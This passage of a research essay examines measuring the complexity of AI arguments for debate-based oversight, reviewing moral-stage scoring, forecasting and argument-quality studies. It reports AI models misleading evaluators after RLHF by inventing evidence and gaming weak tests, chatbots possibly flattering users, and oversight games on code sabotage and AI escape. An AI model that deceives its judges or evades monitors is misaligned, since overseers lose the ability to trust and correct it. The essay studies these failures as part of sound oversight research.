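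The 83 human respondents' answers were a harder test. Weighted kappa between the model's labels and the human consensus labels was 0.49. Pairs of human raters scored between 0.49 and 0.81 on the same measure, so the model agreed with the consensus about as well as the pair of raters who agreed least. The kappa of 0.31 among the three human raters is not directly comparable because it is unweighted, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

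The model also came within half a stage of the human label in 83% of cases, but calling everybody stage 3/4 would have done about as well. At least two human raters agreed on 75 of the people, and they placed 18 of these at stage 3, 17 at 3/4 and 28 at stage 4. A guess of 3/4 would therefore have been within half a stage for 63 of the 75, or 84%. Exact agreement is more informative. It was 46% for the model, and would have been 37% if everybody had been called stage 4.

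Xiao and colleagues then asked 29 language models to complete the sentences as themselves. Newer models scored higher. In a regression, release date and whether a model was a compact version together accounted for about 70% of the variation in scores. Llama 2 and Llama 3 scored at stage 3, most recent models at stage 4, GPT-5.5 at stage 4/5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did all the rating, with no human check. It rated each model three times, which tests the consistency of its ratings but not their accuracy. It gave itself a 4, below several competitors, so it probably wasn't simply favouring itself. Its treatment of short answers is a worse problem. It placed GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2, the lowest rating, because that model had answered with single words such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate". But the instructions were to give the first thought that came to mind, and a single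 word was allowed. Under the guide for human raters, brief answers call for less confidence in the rating, since a person who writes one word may be capable of much more.

Some of the rise across generations may therefore reflect newer models' tendency to write fuller sentences. The regression did not control for answer length. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini put DeepSeek R1 at stage 4 while describing R1's answers as concise.

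In a follow-up, the human participants asked the chatbots they normally used to assess their stage from past conversations. For the 69 people with a full set of scores, the chatbots gave an average stage of 4.15. Human raters had given the same people an average of 3.67 on the questionnaire, and a language model had given them 3.53. The chatbots and human raters showed almost no agreement beyond chance (kappa = 0.02), and 41% of their paired ratings differed by at least a full stage.

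Xiao and colleagues attribute the inflation mainly to conversation as a medium. Their design can't show this, because the rater changed along with the text. Each chatbot rated its own user, so the inflation could also come from chatbots' tendency to flatter. Either explanation would be a problem for scoring judges from the questions they type during a debate or a consultancy. Those questions are the easiest sample of a judge's reasoning to collect, and they are much more like a chat log than a questionnaire.

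### Thirteen models near the top of Kohlberg's scale

Moral dilemmas call for a justification, so answers to them are closer to arguments than sentence completions are. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Aryan Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 such answers from 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models responded to six dilemmas, including Heinz's, the trolley problem and a doctor's decision whether to tell a patient the truth. They answered each dilemma under three prompts, which asked a plain question, requested step-by-step reasoning, or asked the model to answer as a moral philosopher. Three language models, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, rated the answers.

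| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical human share, according to Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 together account for 86% of the answers, but that figure may be too low. A chart in the same paper shows answers below stage 5 from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. About 11% of each model's answers are at stage 4, and none are lower. This would put about 98% of all answers at the top two stages. The percentages in the table also imply a mean stage of 5.12, while the 13 models' own means average 5.38. Under either set of figures, the raters placed most answers at stages 5 and 6.

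The human column is less precise than it looks. Kasat and colleagues based it partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded people's choices about whom a driverless car should spare but did not assign anyone a Kohlberg stage.

No human scored the models' answers. The paper gives the three raters' average ratings, which were 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, as evidence that they agreed, but raters can have the same average and still disagree. If one rater gave stage 5 to the first 50 answers and stage 6 to the next 50, and another did the reverse, both would average 5.5 and they would disagree about every answer. A kappa would have shown whether the raters agreed on individual answers, but the paper doesn't report one. It does report that the raters were more confident about answers at stages 5 and 6 than about lower ones, but a language model's stated confidence is not a measure of its accuracy.

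Kasat and colleagues also report that the models reason at almost the same stage whatever the dilemma, with a consistency index above 0.90 for every model, though one of their captions describes DeepSeek-V3.1's consistency as notably low. The average stage ranged from 5.28 on a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem. If almost all answers are at stage 5 or 6, that difference means the share at stage 6 was about 33 percentage points higher on the trolley problem. The average varied slightly more with the type of instruction, from 5.20 for the plain question to 5.61 for the philosopher. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but that does not show that instructions have no effect.

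Some models' justifications also seemed to be at a different stage from their choices. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B most often gave a stage 5 or 6 justification for what the paper classes as a stage 3 or 4 action. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral decoupling* and consider it their most direct evidence that something is wrong with the models' reasoning.

But it is hard to assign a stage to an action, because in Kohlberg's scheme the stage belongs to the reasons. People can argue for either choice at any stage, as the two opposite sets of statements about Heinz in the Dutch and Russian sorting study show. Yet parts of the paper treat breaking a rule as the principled choice. In the doctor's dilemma, nearly all the models followed the rule, presumably by telling the truth, and a patient's right to know is a good stage 5 reason for doing so. In the trolley, stolen food and promise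 dilemmas, nearly all of them broke the rule. Their choices therefore depended on the problem, which fits poorly with the claim that they gave the same answer to everything. A real contradiction would be an argument for one action followed by a recommendation of the other, and researchers could count those without using stages.

### Rhetoric without reasoning?

Kasat and colleagues interpret these results as *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people. They argue that if models really developed moral reasoning, larger models would reach clearly higher stages, different dilemmas would draw out different stages, and the overall pattern would look like that of human adults.

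Reinforcement learning from human feedback could plausibly produce high scores, because raters are likely to reward answers that appeal to dignity, fairness and universal rights, which is also how reasoning at Kohlberg's top stages sounds. Even Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 5.17.

The predictions are a weaker test than they appear, because language models don't develop the way children do. People reach stage 5 after years at lower stages, but a model trained on the writing of adults might acquire adult reasoning, adult rhetoric or both without going through those stages. The absence of earlier stages therefore can't show which of them it acquired. Uniform answers aren't a sign of empty rhetoric either, since a good student of ethics would probably also give stage 5 answers to six famous dilemmas. An interviewer would use follow-up questions to find out how much the student understood,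 but nobody asked the models any.

The overlap between the scale and the training also makes the argument somewhat circular, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. If training rewards stage 5 language and the scale gives that language a high score, we should expect high scores whether or not there is reasoning behind them. As a partial control, they offer Qwen3-30B Coder, which was tuned for programming and so should have had less training in moral language. They say it scored lower, but their table lists it at 5.33, above GPT-4o at 5.22 and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

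Human scoring would avoid some of this circularity, and one earlier study used it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, had 14 models play a teacher facing 88 dilemmas, such as whether to keep a student's secret when school rules forbid it. Nine experts in education and ethics assigned every answer to one of Kohlberg's three broad levels, scored as 1 (stages 1 and 2), 2 (stages 3 and 4) or 3 (stages 5 and 6). Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, and having only three categories probably helped them agree.

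The experts scored some models near the middle level. DeepSeek-R1, which averaged stage 5.33 in Kasat's study, scored 1.97 out of 3 in English, so nearly all its answers must have been at the middle level. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 2.00. These dilemmas set care for a student against school rules, and playing a teacher may lead a model to talk about rules. If so, the stage of a model's answers depends on the situation after all.

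Scores also seem to depend on the language. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.93 and DeepSeek-R1 2.92, while Claude 3.7 hardly changed, going from 2.77 in English to 2.86 in Chinese. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models absorb different moral norms from their training text in each language. The English scores fall oddly into two groups, with five models at almost exactly 2 and nine between 2.5 and 2.8, and neither model size nor country of origin explains the split. One model has identical scores in English and Chinese on all five types of dilemma, which looks like a copying error.

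The evidence is compatible with moral ventriloquism but doesn't establish it, and Kasat and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They propose a better test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most principled recommends the wrong action. A model that relies on rhetoric should get these wrong systematically.

For a judge, much of this dispute doesn't need to be resolved. A judge has to follow a well-constructed stage 5 argument even if a model produced it by imitation. The score is misleading only if the text itself lacks the structure of a stage 5 argument.

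### When words and structure come apart

Here is what such a text might look like, on the same invented question of whether a hospital should adopt an AI triage tool:

> A responsible decision must integrate the clinical and ethical dimensions of triage within a dynamic framework of mutual accountability. The tool embodies this integration, harmonising systemic efficiency with the inherent dignity of every patient. The hospital should therefore adopt it.

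It mentions two dimensions and says that the tool integrates them, but it describes neither of them and doesn't explain how the tool does this. What is left is a list of good qualities, which would score at about order 9. The following version uses everyday words:

> Some people judge the tool by how many patients live, which depends on how many very sick people it spots, how often it raises false alarms, and how many doctors are on shift. Others ask what each patient is owed: a reason, a chance to object, and a remedy if something went wrong. A tool can meet one standard and fail the other, but both require someone to catch mistakes and stop them happening again. The tool should therefore be used if nurses can overrule it and their notes are used to fix it.

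This text describes two systems, compares them and bases its recommendation on something both require. Its structure puts it at order 12. A program that counts sophisticated vocabulary would very likely rank the first text above the second.

This mistake should be fairly rare with human writers, since their vocabulary and reasoning usually develop together. People do bluff, but someone who has never weighed one standard against another has had little practice with the words for doing so.

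A language model learns those words differently, by predicting the next word of existing text during its basic training. From many examples, it can learn that "dignity" or "fairness" is likely to follow "balancing efficiency with", without representing how efficiency and dignity conflict in a hospital. Keeping track of how a long argument fits together does help a model predict how it ends, and capable models have probably learned a good deal of this structure too. But nothing in the training guarantees that they learn the structure at the same pace as the words.

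*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) makes a related distinction between knowing the rules of a language and using the language to think. It says models handle hierarchical structure within a sentence well, such as making a verb agree with a subject many words earlier. The first triage text above has faultless grammar but doesn't relate its two dimensions to each other.

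Instructions alone can change how advanced a model's writing appears. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), models described birds and cars while playing characters of different ages. As the characters got older, the school grade needed to read the descriptions rose from about fourth to ninth for birds, and from third to about tenth for cars. The paper suggests that the rise was steeper for cars because the oldest characters more often mentioned details such as manufacturers. Such words can raise a grade-level score, although naming a car's maker doesn't connect any ideas. Because a model's writing level also varies with its instructions, a researcher has to score the particular argument that the judge read.

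Models asked for more complex answers mostly write longer ones. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked models for answers at five levels of complexity and measured their length, jargon and information. Length usually rose with the requested level, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made its answers longer at every step for 99% of the questions. Jargon and information rose in some cases and fell in others. When only length increased, the model had sometimes added explanations that made the answer easier.

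This affects automated scoring too. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, models from five families agreed almost perfectly about the complexity of machine-written scenarios, but the complexity score had a correlation of 0.91 with word count. Word count alone could account for about 83% of the variation in the scores. Some correlation is appropriate because complicated decisions take longer to describe, but the paper acknowledges that its instrument does not cleanly separate structure from length. If all the models were responding largely to length, they could easily reach high agreement.

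It is less clear what Kasat's raters were responding to. The paper reports that a model's average stage rose with the *semantic density* of its text (r = 0.61), presumably how much meaning the text packs into its words, and with the complexity of its sentences (r = 0.55). If so, the raters may have been rewarding a dense style. But according to the captions of two charts in the same paper, no such feature reliably predicts stage. One chart shows a regression that uses eight features to predict the average stages of 13 models, which leaves very little data to estimate each effect. It fits closely, as such a regression nearly always will, but is not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

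Other results in the paper suggest that the raters did not rely on vocabulary alone. Nearly all the answers rated stage 6 contained words typical of that stage, as one would expect if the raters looked for keywords. But only about 40% of the GPT-4o answers rated stage 5 contained words typical of stage 5. Qwen3-30B Coder had a sparser moral vocabulary than most models and still averaged 5.33. The raters must also have used something else, possibly the argument's structure, its conclusion or its general tone.

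A direct test would be to give raters texts like the two triage arguments above and see which they rate higher. Rest built a similar check into the Defining Issues Test by including some meaningless statements among the considerations. A respondent who ranks these as important is probably not reading for meaning. Neither Xiao nor Kasat and their colleagues report a comparable check on the language models they used as raters.

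### The general scales

Kegan's stages are tied to the self and Kohlberg's to morality. An AI system might be arguing about aircraft or proteins, so a scale that ignores subject matter would suit it better. But nobody seems to have published a study that applies the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, CLAS or AutoIC to arguments written by a language model. The Kohlberg scores can't replace such a study because the conversion tables disagree so much. It is therefore unknown whether a typical argument from an AI debater is at order 10, which many adults could follow, or at order 12, which few could.

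The SOLO taxonomy (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes) is a similar scale that John Biggs and Kevin Collis developed for students' work. It has five levels. A *prestructural* answer misses the point, a *unistructural* one uses a single relevant idea, and a *multistructural* one lists several without connecting them. A *relational* answer connects them, and an *extended abstract* one extends the result beyond the problem. The pompous triage text and the plain one differed in whether they connected their ideas or only listed them.

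SOLO has been used in research on language models, but apparently to score what people say rather than what the models say. *ToST* (2026), which presents a method for AI tutoring, uses it to assess how well learners understand a problem they discuss with the tutor. It leaves out SOLO's top level because short tutoring dialogues rarely show reasoning of that kind. A debater's 100-word turn may also be too short to show such reasoning, even if the debater is capable of it.

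In 2024 Dempsey ran CLAS on the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible, whose writers can't be interviewed. Many scholars believe these books combine four older sources. According to the abstract on Lectica's list of publications, the program found clear differences between the sources and scored the two known as D and P well above J and E. If those differences are real, CLAS can give a text a usable score without any information about its author. But people wrote all four sources, and they would have learned their vocabulary in the ordinary way.

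## Are more complex arguments more accurate or more persuasive?

A complexity score does not depend on whether a text's conclusion is true. Complex arguments might still be right more often than simple ones, if the habits that produce them also help people reach the truth. In that case, a judge who can't follow either side of a debate would have some reason to favour the more complex argument.

Forecasting tournaments offer a way to check whether more complex arguments are more accurate. People give a probability for an event, such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date, and often write a short rationale. Their forecasts can then be compared with what happened. Research on these rationales uses integrative complexity, the score for recognising and connecting perspectives, rather than the developmental scales.

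### Complexity in forecasters' explanations

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) ran AutoIC on texts from two forecasting tournaments. They expected dialectical complexity (acknowledging that opposing views have merit) to predict accuracy better than elaborative complexity (giving many reasons for one view). Earlier work had linked elaborative complexity to confidence, and geopolitical forecasters are more often too confident than too cautious.

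The results mostly supported this. Among 485 paid online workers in 2019, a forecaster's average dialectical score had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, compared with 0.17 for integrative complexity overall and 0.11 for elaborative complexity. Word count alone had a correlation of 0.12, so the elaborative score predicted accuracy no better than length did. In 1,948 yearly records from an earlier tournament, the dialectical and overall scores both had a correlation of 0.28 with accuracy.

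Almost all these rationales scored near the bottom of the seven-point scale. The study's regression predicts a score of about 1.8 for a 60-word rationale by an untrained person working alone. For a rationale of the same length by a trained "superforecaster" (one of the tournament's top performers) working in a team, it predicts about 2.1. A text needs two developed perspectives to score 3. The data therefore compare one-sided explanations with slightly less one-sided ones, so they can't show whether an argument scoring 6 is more likely to be right than one scoring 4.

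In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the earlier tournament, covering 368 yes-or-no questions. The model rated each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases, expressing extreme confidence, or citing only evidence that fits a favoured outcome. For comparison, they used 122 older text measures, including AutoIC's three scores. They used regression to combine each set of measures into one composite score, then tested both composites on data not used in the fitting.

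They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For a single forecast, the result is

advantage = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (own forecast − outcome)²

If the crowd says 40%, a forecaster says 20% and nothing happens, the advantage is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

| Correlation with accuracy | Cases | New markers | Older text measures |
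|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 55,463 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| One forecaster over a season | 1,770 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The correlations for single forecasts are low partly because of luck. A correct forecast of 10% will still look bad one time in ten, when the event happens. Much of this luck averages out over a season.

Complexity contributed little to the older composite. Its best single measure for individual forecasts, a count of negations, had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy, so none of the three complexity scores can have done better. For whole seasons, the best measure was a program that detects comparisons with similar past cases, with a correlation of 0.28. The regression for individual forecasts gave the complexity scores no weight, and the one for seasons gave dialectical complexity a twelfth of the weight it gave those comparisons. Such a regression drops measures that overlap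 with others, so a weight of zero does not mean that complexity and accuracy are unrelated.

A judge usually has two particular arguments to compare, not two track records. If complexity and accuracy both followed normal curves with correlation r, the more complex of two randomly chosen arguments would be the more accurate one with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.03 this is 51%. The figure is rough because real forecasting scores are not normally distributed, but it suggests that a judge would gain very little by siding with the more complex argument. Even the new markers, with r = 0.19, would raise the figure only to 56%.

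The new markers suggest that some arguments are too simple. For whole seasons, the largest negative weight went to reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view. But abstract reasoning also had a negative weight, and for single forecasts concrete reasoning had a positive one. "Abstract" here means concerned with distant goals and with why things happen, which differs from the abstract order on a developmental scale. Still, a scale that rates people higher for using more general concepts may not track what makes forecasts accurate. The markers were also better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. Average accuracy rose steeply across the lowest third of marker scores and was nearly flat above it.

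These forecasters were trying to be right, but an AI system assigned to defend an answer may not be. A writer who benefits from looking balanced can add a "however" to any argument. An experiment in the tournament's fourth year hints at the effect of such incentives. The organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that this added 21 words to a base of about 32 per rationale, but improved accuracy by only 0.04 of a standard deviation. Working in a team added 9 words and improved accuracy by 0.18 of a standard deviation.

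### What readers approve of

In the same year, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings. The average rating correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.07, compared with 0.23 for the new markers). It correlated much more strongly with length, measured as the square root of the word count (0.62), although length had almost no relation to accuracy in this sample. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast after accounting for the other markers, but it barely affected the ratings.

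The comparison with the markers is not quite fair to the raters, because GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability, which is itself informative, and the raters did not. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the extremeness of a forecast and its distance from the consensus predicted accuracy better than the language of the rationale. Raters also did better in a second dataset of 42,809 rationales for questions that resolved in 2025. Their helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly above the markers' 0.16, but their correlation with length was still 0.53.

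In the 2019 tournament, word count correlated above 0.70 with all three of AutoIC's scores. Readers who reward length will therefore tend to reward complex arguments, even if they ignore how the reasoning fits together.

Readers can approve of an argument without changing their minds. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Schwartz and colleagues that examined how forecasters revised their probabilities after reading one another's comments. Revisions tended to be more accurate when the comments contained conjunctions that connect ideas, such as "though", "since" and "whereas". This is modest evidence that connected reasoning can help readers, at least when writer and reader both want the right answer.

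Research on AI-written persuasion has often measured the text rather than its effect on readers. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer et al., 2025) compared human and AI replies to 13,498 social and political posts on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The human replies were the most and least popular ones to each post, and the AI replies came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Trained classifiers scored every reply from 0 to 1 on 27 aspects of argument quality. On average, the AI replies scored higher than the human ones by 0.31 for impact, 0.24 for rhetorical effectiveness and 0.18 for cogency. People referred more to others in the discussion and more often asked them to justify their claims.

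The models got these scores without writing in a markedly more complex way. Their vocabulary was less varied than people's, although longer texts repeat more words anyway. The differences in readability and syntax were not among the largest. Dönmez and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Palmer and Spirling in which models' arguments were simpler and more positive in tone than people's. On some topics, readers who didn't know who had written the arguments preferred the models', so a simple style may also be persuasive.

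None of this shows that the models changed more minds. The forum lets users mark replies that changed their view, but Dönmez and colleagues found these marks too sparse and uneven to use. The three models are also several generations old, so their results may not apply to current models.

Later work also suggests caution about automatic scores of argument quality. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 open-weight models which of two arguments was better in logic, in rhetoric, or in helping to resolve a disagreement. Even the best model agreed only moderately with human choices (kappa = 0.49). Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human judgments, because only one crowdworker judged each pair. But if models and people often differ over which argument is better, a high machine score for "impact" is weak evidence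 that an argument would persuade a human judge.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used small models of the time to test whether training on approval makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Human evaluators judged the output from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

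Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after, when the training reward imitated human verdicts on similar arguments. When the reward was based on general preferences between chatbots' answers, the acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The acceptance rate for incorrect programs rose by 18 points.

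The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence, and made arguments that were consistent but untrue or that hid a causal fallacy. The programs became harder to read, and some passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write but failed others. Wen and colleagues did not measure complexity, and only the less readable programs suggest that it rose. Many of the evaluators' mistakes probably came from lack of time, because a story of about 5,000 tokens is too long to read in three minutes.

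*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the experiment's code. During training, the model received only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for human raters, received none of the story, so it could not check whether answers were correct, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

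They reran the version based on chatbot preferences with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both sides the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, and the older model or its prompts probably contributed to the original pattern.

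Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They also accept the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. Their criticism means the 2024 figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

The reward model in the faulty set-up never sees the story, so it can reward an argument only for how it sounds. A human judge who has the whole story but can't follow the reasoning is in much the same position, and more reading time would not necessarily help.

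### Four combinations

An argument's complexity doesn't determine whether it is sound, even when two arguments use the same figures. In the earlier example of two drugs, drug A did better in both mild and severe cases but worse overall, because doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients. The simple argument from the overall results was therefore wrong, and the more complex one, which took severity into account, was right.

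Now suppose that a hospital assigned the drugs at random, and that the two groups are patients whose blood pressure was low or high a week *after* treatment. A again does better in both groups. But 90 of the 100 patients who took B ended up with low blood pressure, compared with only 10 of those who took A, and most patients with low blood pressure recovered. B helps by lowering blood pressure, so comparing patients with the same blood pressure hides its benefit. This time the totals correctly favor B, and the more complex argument for A is wrong.

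| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Compare totals after random assignment, and choose B | Compare totals when A went to the sickest, and choose B |
| **Complex** | Compare patients who were equally ill before treatment, and choose A | Compare patients with equal blood pressure after treatment, and choose A |

The two complex arguments have the same structure, and a scorer who does not check facts would put them at the same level.

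A simple, sound argument is the least dangerous because the judge can check it, though it may seem weak next to a longer opposing argument. A simple, unsound argument is usually easy to refute with the right fact, in this case how doctors chose who got which drug. It does more harm when the argument against it is complex, because the judge may understand only the unsound argument.

A judge may reject a complex argument even though it is sound. In training, this would teach a system to avoid correct answers that its judges can't follow. A judge who accepts the argument because of its length or tone also does some harm, by rewarding qualities that a false argument can easily share.

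The most dangerous combination is complex and unsound. A judge could check every fraction in the blood-pressure argument and find no error. Someone who had recently learned the lesson about severity might be especially ready to accept it, because it looks like the same lesson. If s is the share of arguments that are sound, and the judge approves a share a of the sound ones and a share f of the unsound ones, then

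P(sound, given approval) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)f)

Suppose half the arguments are sound. If a judge approves 90% of the sound arguments and 30% of the unsound ones, 75% of the approved arguments are sound. If the arguments are too complex for the judge to follow and the judge approves 90% of both kinds, 50% of the approved arguments are sound, the same share as among all the arguments.

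## How do debate experiments measure the gap now, and what do they find?

Experiments with real judges supply approval rates for this formula. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after a consultancy with GPT-4o. The judges ended up agreeing with the model in 84% of the sessions where it argued for the right answer and 63% of those where it argued for the wrong one. Of the answers they approved, 56% were correct.

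Those figures don't show why the judges accepted so many wrong answers. The researchers had given GPT-4o reference sources, so it had an advantage in information as well as any advantage in ability. Every experiment of this kind has to create or estimate such an advantage, and researchers have done so by hiding texts from judges, recruiting judges who don't know the subject, and comparing models by benchmark score or Elo rating. None of these methods measures whether a judge can follow the reasoning in a particular argument.

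### Hidden texts, non-experts and benchmark scores

Early experiments usually hid a text from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, and non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw. Debate offered these judges little benefit over answering directly, according to Carro and colleagues.

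Hiding a text from the judge creates a clear difference in information but doesn't change the judge's ability. A brilliant reader who hasn't seen the story counts as a weak judge, but only until a debater quotes the right line. The sophisticated lies that worry Jiang and colleagues, however, can mislead even a judge who has all the relevant knowledge.

Recruiting non-experts is closer to real oversight. Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that few people know well, from supersonic aircraft to mirror-image biological molecules, and asked participants about them before and after the debate. Average accuracy before the debate was 48.5%, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the participants lacked the facts, but it doesn't measure how complex their reasoning is.

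Benchmark scores combine more abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and care, so two models can get the same score for different reasons. An average over thousands of questions also doesn't show how well either model would handle a particular argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a more specific comparison by first testing the debater and the judge on the problems used in its debates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater, solved 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, solved 12.5%. But debate depends on the judge's ability to check someone else's solution, which a judge may be able to do even for a puzzle it can't solve.

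### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven, or about 9%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to study how oversight changes as the gap grows. The researchers treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. Language models played both roles. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers also gave each model separate ratings for how well it played each role in four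 games.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates from lines fitted to the games' results, rather than observing them directly. The rates are for a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each give 49% overall. The table uses the number of steps with the highest estimated success rate for each game, so the estimate for a single step would be no higher. The rates generally fall as the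 gap widens.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. That high baseline is the main reason debate looks much safer than the other games.

The debate game gave a more encouraging result. On most question sets, judges with higher general ratings did better, and debaters with higher ratings were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues consider this promising for oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers, without needing to follow the debate.

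The Elo gap is similarly ambiguous in the sabotage game. Stronger models won more often, but only because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Once a program worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the overseer. The Elo gap therefore reflected programming skill, not how well the models hid their sabotage. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which style of answer people like, and human judges don't have Arena ratings.

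### People judging Claude's debates

The largest recent experiment with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, was published in October 2026. Its five parts had 507 participants, but the main comparison is between the 92 people who read a debate and the 80 who questioned a single consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 people). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 people were right before and 39 after, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The consultant changed a larger share of people's answers than the debaters did, but accuracy did not improve. Confidence also rose more after consultancy, from 57% to 73%, than after debate, from 58% to 68%.

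The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 39 out of 80. The evidence for debate is the difference in how much the two groups changed, and a simple test of that difference gives a p value of about 0.03, uncorrected for the study's other comparisons.

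Most of the gain came from people who started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among people with a true general belief. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 58.4%, close to the main debate group's, but not significantly above chance either.

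The debates were not very complex. In the one about supersonic aircraft, one debater argued that the United States had restricted a real market, since the Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Each argument is a single chain of reasoning from a claim to a conclusion, which would probably put it at about the formal order, 10. A judge mainly needed to know whether the Concorde had flown, and one debater supplied that fact. Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple but difficult in its subject matter, and suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

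Judges could also be more accurate in groups. When the researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the final figure to 65%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool.

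### Why AI judges did worse in one study and better in another

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. The table shows accuracy for people and for models given no instructions about what to believe. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
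| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

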